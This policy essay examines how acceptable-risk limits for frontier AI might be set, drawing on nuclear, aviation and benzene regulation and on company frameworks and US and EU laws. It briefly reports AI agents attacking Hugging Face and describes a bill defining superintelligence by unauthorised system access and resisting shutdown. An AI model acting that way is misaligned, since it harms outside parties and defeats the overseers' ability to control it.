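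A new tram also does much the same job as the old one, whereas people buy a new AI model because it can do more. Suppose criminals succeed in 5% of their attacks with the old model and would succeed in 15% with the new one. To keep the harm at its old level, the new safeguards would have to stop two-thirds of the attempts that the old ones let through. This test is demanding but reasonable, because it requires protection to increase in step with ability.

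### What a borrowed limit offers

The main argument for comparison is that officials who hold a nuclear power station to a strict limit should be able to explain why they hold an AI company to a looser one. ONR says a whole site's chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year. The forecasts in Williams and colleagues' survey imply that AI able to match top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills over 100,000. That increase is 1,200 times the nuclear limit, and the minimum death toll it refers to is 1,000 times as high.

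The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecast covers AI use worldwide and the limit covers one site. If the world had 200 nuclear sites and each was exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be about 0.2% a year. The increase from AI would then be six times the nuclear figure instead of 1,200 times. The harm from AI would still be far larger, and the forecast would still be uncertain, but officials would understand much better the risk they were being asked to accept.

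A borrowed limit is also quick to adopt and harder to relax later. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance discourages a company from deciding that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and helps it spend its safety budget consistently. They recommend using the threshold mainly to help choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for it to settle release decisions by itself.

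They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. ONR, which has dealt with the same temptation, tells inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation until it just meets a target, since a small change in an estimate "does not make an unsafe situation safe". When a site only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate.

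A numerical risk limit is only part of what makes these industries safe. Behrens and Özcan find that governments usually decide what risk is acceptable, after weighing the benefits, and that outside inspectors then check compliance. An AI company that adopts the nuclear industry's limit and checks its own compliance has copied the easiest part of this system, without the government decision or the outside inspection.

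### One in a million, eight billion times

A limit designed for the neighbours of a power station can mean something very different for a product that reaches everyone. If 50,000 people live near a site and each has a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, the expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years. If an AI model exposed the whole world to the same individual risk, the toll would be

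8,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 8,000 expected deaths a year.

At the upper nuclear level, 1 in 10,000, it would be 800,000.

The model's benefits may also reach 8 billion people, and each person's risk may still be tiny, but an individual limit ignores whether people die separately or together. A model that killed 8,000 people every year would create a one-in-a-million yearly risk for each person. So would a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 8 million people, or one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. Few people would regard these as equally acceptable.

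ONR's separate limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people addresses this problem. The model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 8 million would meet the individual limit but exceed the large-accident limit a hundredfold. An AI company that adopts the individual limit should therefore adopt the large-accident limit too.

The aviation figure is similarly difficult to apply, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. A company that allowed one catastrophe per billion conversations would be allowing one a day if its model held a billion conversations a day.

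AI also lacks an accident record like aviation's. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era figures because long service experience has shown that its whole method, including the safeguards against single failures, works acceptably. AI incidents so far are mostly much smaller than the disasters that thresholds are meant to prevent, and each new model makes the record less relevant. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, and recommends adding safety margins and erring on the side of caution. If a model's estimated risk lay somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, the range would include both nuclear levels, and the comparison couldn't show whether the model was acceptable.

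### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

Companies often avoid these difficulties by estimating only marginal risk, which is the risk a release would add to what already exists. This is useful to know because withholding a model may protect nobody if criminals can already download an equally capable one.

Several companies can each add almost nothing to the risk and still do great harm together. Suppose hackers cause $100 million of damage a year without AI. Either of two rival models would raise the damage to $300 million, and having both would raise it no further, because criminals need only one. Once both are on sale, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. If both withdrew, the damage would fall by $200 million.

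The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Raman and colleagues advise developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against "appropriate base cases". In the example, the increase is $200 million if the base case is a world without either model, and zero if it is a world with the rival's model.

A baseline that moves with the market can also drift. Suppose a company lets each release carry up to 5% more risk than the one before. After 20 releases, the risk could be

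1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times its original level. It would have doubled by the fifteenth release, although no single decision allowed an increase of more than 5%. If five companies each released four models a year and compared every model with the newest one on the market, they could get there in a year.

Fixing the baseline at a particular date would stop the drift. If every release had to stay within 5% of the original risk, a second 5% increase would break the rule, because the two together would raise risk by about 10%. The nuclear rules go further and require reductions in risk. British operators must by law make any reasonably practicable safety improvement, even at a site that already meets the stricter level.

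A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Once somebody has published the weights of a dangerous model, no other company can restore the old level of risk, so a strict rule might block releases that add no risk. Companies could report both the increase in risk over the current market, which would show the effect of this release, and the increase since a fixed date, which would show the cumulative effect of the industry.

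### When a competitor has not held back

Some companies have written a comparison with competitors into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with comparably dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

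OpenAI's reason is that such a release would already have raised the danger, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This is the argument from marginal risk, and it has the same weakness. If every company had this clause, the least careful one would set the standard, and the others would need to be only slightly more careful. The wording may also change, as Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

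Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a larger change to Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

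OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic's applies whenever a competitor is close behind, even if that competitor has behaved responsibly.

Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. That could well be true. A company also has some reason to admit in advance what it would do under pressure, since a promise it would break gives the public false reassurance.

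Critics reply that a rule of this kind can fail when it matters most. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. The company also judges its own lead and has a financial interest in the answer. If three companies are within a few months of one another and all think the next model is too dangerous to build, none has a significant lead, so the rule doesn't require any of them to stop.

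The three companies could avoid this by each promising instead to pause if the other two do. They would need an outsider to check that all three had paused, and a fourth company that hadn't signed could still carry on.

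## Leaving the limit to political choice

Companies find it hard to hold one another to a limit, but a government can impose one on all of them. So far, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used that power mainly to make companies write and publish their own limits. They have specified which companies must do this and what the documents must cover, but have rarely set how much risk is acceptable.

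### Who bears the risk and who benefits

In the earlier hacking example, software companies gained from the model's release and hospitals suffered most of the losses. Any limit on the damage also determines how much harm hospitals must accept for the software companies' benefit.

Adding up the harm doesn't avoid that choice. Suppose one product disables a single person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each, so the total is the same. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes two ways to compare such products, both discussed by Chauncey Starr, the engineer who inferred acceptable risks from people's behaviour. One is to treat the first product as worse, because each extra day of disability harms the same person more than the last. The other is to compare only the totals. Starr associated the second with autocratic governments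 and thought democracies used a mixture. He also thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with estimating the risk.

Whoever profits from a release has a reason to judge its risks leniently. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety, and argues that there is little reason to treat AI differently. Its example is Google, which reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google had set the level itself, and it alone decided whether the model had reached it and how to respond.

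A numerical limit can hide the fact that somebody chose it, as specialists warned in the discussions behind the UK and OECD article *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Somebody had to decide to set a limit at one death per million people a year rather than two, even though the figure looks like a scientific finding.

### Forms of political choice

| Form | Who decides | Example for AI | Strength and weakness |
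|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected legislators | California's definition of a catastrophic risk | Binding and public, but slow to correct |
| Delegated regulation | An agency, within bounds set by legislators | The European Commission's power to change the EU's compute threshold | Quicker, but further from voters |
| Ministerial decision | One senior official | A proposed US power to suspend a dangerous model | Can take days, but depends on one person |
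| International agreement | Governments, by negotiation | The promise in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds | Can cover rivals abroad, but any country can stay out |
| Public consultation or citizens' panel | Participants advise and officials decide | The OECD's 2024 consultation on thresholds | Brings in people's values, but officials can ignore it |

Governments often combine these forms. A legislature can pass a broad rule, let an agency set the numbers and still overrule it later, as the US Congress did over saccharin.

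In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines that an international agreement might contain, which Schuett and colleagues list. One is that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Before governments could enforce this, negotiators would need to agree how large a loss is serious and which test counts as proof that a system could cause one, since a model that completes six of ten attacks on a practice network hasn't cost anyone money.

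### What 166 specialists wanted

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford surveyed 166 specialists on who should set thresholds. Respondents rated their agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
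| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics and affected people | 1.08 |

The specialists firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies. Their rating for governments, −0.42, was much milder, falling between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat disagree". Stakeholder panels were popular, but that leaves open how a panel would decide when its members disagree. Requiring unanimity would let an AI company on the panel block a strict limit.

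The respondents agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42) but not on what it should be. For capability thresholds, they favoured descriptions of how harm could come about (1.05) over trials of how much a model helps people (0.61). They only weakly supported deriving capability thresholds from a prior limit on risk (0.54). People in the private sector were neutral (−0.08), while everyone else leaned towards it (0.70). The difference matters because whoever writes a capability threshold that is not derived from a risk limit decides by default, without saying so, how much risk is tolerable.

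The survey is better evidence of what policy specialists think than of what people in general want. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of experts, and 61% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Respondents rated the public's input lowest of six groups, at 0.66, compared with 1.12 for AI companies and 1.04 for the people most affected. Some worried that ordinary people don't know enough about the technology to contribute much.

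### What the public would accept

An open consultation collects views only from people who choose to take part. Alongside the expert survey, the OECD invited public comments through its website for about two months. Forty-five people took part, and at least three of them also answered the expert survey.

Far more people take part in elections, but they answer a vaguer question. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Opinion polls can be more direct. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults in which 64% said that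 nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

None of this gives officials a specific limit. "Proven safe" could mean a yearly chance of disaster of one in a million or one in a thousand, and someone who voted against a data centre may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI risk.

A citizens' panel could come closer to representing the public. Organisers draw members by lot so that the panel resembles the population. The members hear from specialists who disagree, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations. Ireland used this method to consider its abortion law in 2016 and 2017. Most members of its 99-person assembly recommended liberalising the law, and in 2018 voters chose by 66% to 34% to remove the constitutional ban. People don't need a medical degree to take part in such a debate, because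 much of it concerns their values.

A panel on AI could consider a choice like the one in the hacking example. Public release of the model would add $200 million of damage a year, while restricting it to vetted customers would cut that to $20 million but leave most small businesses without it. Members could say which option they would accept, whether their answer would change if hospitals were the main victims, and what compensation victims should receive. They would have to rely on specialists for the damage estimates, so the organisers should show them the pessimistic estimates as well as the average. Their answers would still be more useful to a minister than a poll on whether people are afraid of AI.

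### Laws that fix the trigger but not the limit

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models below that threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to block the change, or six if either asks for longer.

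The EU AI Act requires developers of models above its threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Under the EU Code of Practice, each company sets that limit itself by defining its own risk tiers. If the Commission later has serious concerns about a model, it can overrule the company by telling it to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a company that refuses.

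California nearly adopted a stronger rule. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but the state would have helped set the limit itself. The governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch". SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would meet the EU's presumption but fall outside California's law. The law leaves developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, though according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must be more open about how they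 define and assess them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 follow the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published protocols, so a developer with a very lenient threshold could pass easily.

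The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, under which a company must disclose its risks but may still sell a bad investment. Unlike investors, who can read about a risk and decide not to buy the shares, the victims of an AI-assisted attack have no choice about whether to take the risk.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The voluntary, one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

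In early December, the White House announced that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended". If a company intended to accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, its controls could pass. An elected president endorsed the accord, so it is a political choice, but it lets the companies set the limit.

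Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the summer of 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research, access secured systems without authorisation and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. Current models can already break into weakly defended practice networks, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on whether a model must meet all the criteria or only some.

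| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The company, though the Commission can overrule it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed | The company, with an auditor checking that it follows its own rules |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company |
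| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary declares an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Congress, through a list of abilities |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but Trump can still veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

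### Objections to political limits

Critics of political limits often begin with speed. More than a year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day its weaker successor took effect, and several generations of models came out in that time. A fixed number can also go out of date. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with a third of the computation each year. After two years, a model as capable as one at the EU's limit would need only

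10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a ninth of the limit, and the EU's presumption would no longer cover it.

This is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of statutes, or to let an agency change them. It is a weaker objection to a statutory limit on harm, because better algorithms don't change how bad 50 deaths are. Legislators could set the tolerable harm and its likelihood, and an agency could update the capabilities that correspond to them. Some delays are also deliberate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a federal proposal that would stop states from responding to new risks for three years. It quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

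An emergency power such as the one in the FRONTIER Act would be faster, but it would come too late for a model whose weights are already public. An official would have to act before the weights are released, when it is hardest to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

Legislators also lack expertise. Few could say whether a test of virology knowledge is good, but they don't need to if specialists give them a range of estimates and let them choose among the consequences. The specialists still have a lot of influence because they choose which options to present. Legislators can reduce that influence by asking a second group of specialists, with no ties to the developer, what the first group left out.

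Lobbying is a harder objection to answer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says a single national rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The industry doesn't always win. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked for a veto, and in 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's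 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

These cases show that companies can weaken a political limit by lobbying, but a company that sets its own limit can weaken it without lobbying anyone. Legislators also hold recorded votes, which their opponents can use against them.

A limit can also be symbolic. One participant in the OECD's consultation warned that a compute threshold set too high would be "a decorative measure". One simple way to check a limit is to try to describe a plausible model that would fail it. The accord does badly on this check because a company can adjust its own standard to fit the model. The state laws do somewhat better, since a developer can break them by hiding an incident or ignoring its own framework. They may also make real limits easier to adopt later. Illinois, for example, requires a state agency to report on safety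 incidents and recommend changes to the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### The charge that experts have displaced democracy

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that technologists have already taken over a political decision. Many people have the opposite worry, that politicians will interfere in a technical matter. In their account, governments hadn't agreed how much risk from AI was acceptable, so AI companies and AI-safety organisations supplied their own answers. They justified looser standards by claiming that the United States was in an arms race with China. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but it warns that military safety standards also influence civilian ones.

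In traditional safety engineering, society first decides what risk it will tolerate and sets a numerical target. In the strictest of four standard classes, for example, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets the target in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the target. They also criticise company claims that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has defined the term. No one can check such a claim until somebody decides what counts as a catastrophe.

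They are right about the order, and later laws haven't corrected it. In California, a developer still writes both its own limit and the argument that it has met that limit.

Their claim that US safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation is less convincing, because they also cite a limit for nuclear power that Starr himself proposed, of about one death per 10,000 people a year. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure likewise began as a calculation by regulators. Experts have long suggested the numbers, but in those industries a public authority then adopted and enforced one, and for AI that step is mostly missing.

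Khlaaf and Myers West also treat many claims about dangerous AI capabilities as speculation. That view is harder to defend for hacking now that models have completed practice attacks from start to finish. But if the danger is real, the public has an even stronger claim to decide how much of it to accept. Many safety specialists agree. Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds, and the 166 specialists rejected company control more firmly than any other option.

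People who make the arms-race argument are judging what is tolerable, because they accept more harm at home to avoid falling behind abroad. An elected government is entitled to make that choice, but voters can judge it only if they know how much extra harm the government has accepted. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines advanced models before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the scheme includes a classified threshold. Officials may have a good reason for secrecy, since listing the exact abilities that worry them could help an attacker. They could still publish the harm and likelihood on which they based the threshold, and let a committee of legislators examine the technical details in private.

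## How US regulators set limits for benzene and saccharin

US courts have already made regulators publish the harm a limit is meant to prevent and how likely that harm is. In the 1980s, two agencies had to do this for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much benzene workers breathe, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much escapes from industrial plants to people living nearby. Congress had set a red line in advance that applied to saccharin, but backed down when the popular sweetener crossed it.

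### Benzene at work

Benzene evaporates easily, so people in refineries, rubber factories and chemical plants inhale it. In 1969, a private standards body agreed by consensus on a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1971, the government adopted that figure as law, making it the first federal limit. At the time, experts knew that benzene caused blood disorders, but the evidence that it caused leukaemia was still accumulating.

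In April 1977, government researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. The researchers wrongly suggested that the air there had generally contained no more than 15 ppm of benzene, which made the legal limit look dangerous. OSHA later conceded that the study didn't show this.

By then OSHA was relying on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. The agency presumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the limit at the lowest level industry could reach without being ruined. When it proposed 1 ppm, it asked the public whether a lower level was feasible, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA issued the rule in February 1978.

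Employers would have had to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that produce benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that estimate but did not offer its own.

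The oil industry sued, and on 2 July 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote the lead opinion. He reasoned that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since people accept the risks of driving and breathing city air. Before tightening a limit, OSHA therefore had to show that the existing one probably left workers at significant risk. He declined to put a number on "significant" but gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour.

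Stevens also noticed that OSHA hadn't followed its own policy of treating no level of benzene as safe. Under that policy, workers breathing less than 0.5 ppm needed medical checks too, but OSHA had exempted their employers, largely because the small benefit didn't justify the cost. OSHA was already deciding which risks were too small to matter, but it hadn't published a general test for doing so.

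OSHA might have had a defensible case if it had accepted the industry's own estimate and explained why that risk was too high. Two deaths every six years would be 15 over a 45-year working life, or one for every 2,000 of the 30,000 workers, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA lost because it had never found that the risk was too high, and Stevens took care not to say whether the evidence would have supported that finding.

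The justices in the majority disagreed about who should weigh lives against money. Justice Powell thought OSHA also had to show that the costs were reasonable in relation to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist thought the choice belonged to Congress, which had delegated it to OSHA without guidance on where to set the limit. In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA didn't have to balance costs against benefits. Once OSHA had found a significant risk, it could require the most protective feasible limit.

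### What the estimates changed

By 1987, researchers could connect leukaemia to the amount of benzene people had breathed. *Benzene and leukemia*, a study published that year, grouped Ohio rubber workers by total exposure in ppm-years, the concentration in parts per million multiplied by the years of exposure.

| Total exposure (ppm-years) | Equivalent over 40 years | Leukaemia deaths relative to the expected number |
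|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Under 1 ppm | 1.1 times |
| 40 to 199 | 1 to 5 ppm | 3.2 times |
| 200 to 399 | 5 to 10 ppm | 11.9 times |
| 400 or more | 10 ppm or more | 66 times |

The study included only nine leukaemia deaths, so each ratio is rough. The steady rise with exposure is still strong evidence that benzene was the cause, and the old legal limit fell in the exposure band with the highest ratio.

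OSHA estimated that benzene would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths among 1,000 people who worked at 10 ppm for 45 years, and about 10 at 1 ppm, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016). These estimates gave OSHA its finding of significant risk. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 ppm from 10 December that year, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm.

Those were the same two numbers as in 1978. Ten deaths per 1,000 is ten times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on, so by his example the new limit still left a significant risk. The risk estimates gave OSHA the right to act, but it stopped at 1 ppm because it considered that the lowest feasible level.

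They did change what people could argue about. Workers could see how much danger remained, and critics could compare it with the cost. Take the refinery workers at $82,000 each, leaving later running costs aside. If they had been breathing 10 ppm, the rule would have cut each one's risk of death by 8.5 percentage points, at a cost of

$82,000 ÷ 0.085 ≈ $1 million per death avoided.

If the workers had been breathing only 2 ppm of benzene, the cost would have been about $9 million. Nobody could have made that calculation from OSHA's explanation in 1978.

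The second round of consultation also affected the final rule, which included a limit on short bursts of exposure. In March 1986, NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace safety, had told OSHA that limiting average exposure to 1 ppm wouldn't protect workers enough without one.

Workers paid for the delay. Between 1978 and 1987, about 9,600 of them breathed between 1 and 10 ppm, according to *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*. Suppose their average was 3 ppm, which is an invented figure. On OSHA's estimates, each additional 1 ppm adds about 9.4 deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years, so nine years at 2 ppm above the new limit would eventually cause

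9,600 × 2 × 0.0094 × (9 ÷ 45) ≈ 36 deaths.

The demand for reasons explains only part of the delay. The litigation over the 1978 rule lasted a little over two years, and OSHA then took five more to propose a replacement.

OSHA still relied on the 1987 finding in a 2025 notice also titled *Benzene*, and the limit in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, was still 1 ppm in July 2026. A limit based on what factories could achieve in 1987 should be tightened as equipment improves, but OSHA hasn't done that in almost forty years.

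### Benzene outside the plant

EPA arrived at its own benzene rules differently. In 1984, it withdrew proposed limits for three kinds of benzene source because the risks, and the reductions it could achieve, seemed too small to justify federal rules. An environmental group sued. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled in a related case about vinyl chloride that EPA had considered cost too early. The agency first had to decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone, and could then consider cost only in deciding how far below that level to reduce the risk.

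EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) turned the ruling into a procedure. In the first step, EPA estimates the cancer risk of an imaginary person who breathes the highest outdoor concentration near a plant, 24 hours a day for 70 years. If that lifetime risk is no higher than about 1 in 10,000, EPA presumes it is acceptable. It then checks that presumption against other health information, such as how many people live nearby, how many cancer cases to expect in total and how strong the evidence is. EPA gives more weight to a substance known to cause cancer in people than to one suspected from a few animal tests, even if the calculated risk is the same.

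In the second step, EPA tries to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, and weighs cost and technical feasibility when deciding how much more to require. This step produces the rule that companies must obey.

EPA applied the procedure to four kinds of source. A fifth industry had stopped using benzene. Costs are in 1988 dollars, except in the first row, which gives a 1982 figure that EPA expected to be about the same.

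| Source | Highest individual lifetime risk | Expected cancer cases a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 | Nothing new; more control would cost $0.2 million a year for a negligible gain |
| Storage tanks | Up to 4 in 10,000, cut to 3 in 100,000 | Up to 0.1, cut to 0.04 | Better roofs and seals, but not a further step at $1.3 million a year |
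| Plants recovering chemicals from coke-making | 7 in 1,000, cut to 2 in 10,000 | 2, cut to 0.05 | Enclosed equipment, but not a further step at $8.8 million a year |
| Leaks from pumps and valves | 6 in 10,000 on paper | 0.2 | Nothing new; more control would cost $75 million a year |

The risk estimates rest mainly on studies of workers and models of how benzene spreads, with cautious assumptions where evidence is lacking. Those assumptions also involve value judgments. *Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), a law-review article, argued that the purpose of a law and the consequences of error should shape such estimates, because "good science" alone can't determine them.

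EPA's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 was a policy decision, though it looks like the result of a comparison with accepted risks. The court had told EPA to decide what risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", so EPA surveyed everyday risks and found lifetime risks of death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. EPA observed that 1 in 10,000 fell within this range, was lower than many common risks and matched many of its own earlier decisions. The comparison showed that the ceiling wasn't unusual, but such a wide range could have supported almost any limit.

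EPA had considered other ceilings, which would have given very different results. With a limit of 1 in a million on the most exposed person's risk, all four sources would have failed the first step. With a limit of one cancer case a year nationwide, only the coke plants would have failed, because too few people live near the other sources to produce many cases. A limit on individual risk protects the people living closest to a source, who can still face a very high risk under a limit on total cases. EPA decided to consider both individual risk and total cases.

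The second step combines evidence with another policy choice. For storage tanks, the evidence was that additional controls would have prevented one case of cancer every 100 years at a cost of $1.3 million a year, or $130 million per case. The policy choice was to reject the controls at that price.

EPA also treated the ceiling as flexible. The final risk estimate was twice the presumed limit for the coke plants and six times the limit for the leaks. EPA accepted both because it believed the emission figures were too high. For the leaks, it had new information from companies but hadn't yet been able to calculate a better estimate. Britain's nuclear inspectors, by contrast, take a pessimistic view when an estimate only just meets a target. EPA may well have been right about the leaks, and it published its reasons, so opponents could challenge them. An AI company that privately explained away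 an estimate above its limit would deserve less trust.

The court's requirement that EPA consider health first seems to have made some difference. In 1984, EPA considered all factors together and imposed no requirements on the storage tanks or the ethylbenzene and styrene plants. In 1989, it considered health first and required new controls on the tanks. EPA had also revised some of its risk estimates in between, so the order may not explain the whole change.

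EPA complained that the separation made it decide whether a risk was acceptable without considering benefits or feasibility, which EPA "(or anyone) would normally consider". Fischhoff and colleagues had made the same point in 1980, arguing that acceptability depends on the alternatives. The advantage of the separation is that regulators can't call a dangerous level safe just because the remedy is expensive.

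Deciding on acceptable risk first was also slow. EPA had regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants by 1990, when Congress changed the order of the steps for large industrial sources. As the National Academies describe the new system, EPA first requires controls based on available technology, then assesses the remaining risk and tightens the rules if necessary. For AI, this would mean requiring the best available safeguards at once, while officials were still deciding what risk was tolerable. This would provide some protection sooner, but a model that was too dangerous even with those safeguards might be on sale before officials assessed the remaining risk.

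OSHA and EPA also tolerated very different risks from benzene. A worker exposed at OSHA's limit faced a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, while EPA's presumed ceiling for someone living nearby was 1 in 10,000. Workers, unlike neighbours, are paid, but the gap exists mainly because Congress gave the agencies different instructions.

### Saccharin and the Delaney clause

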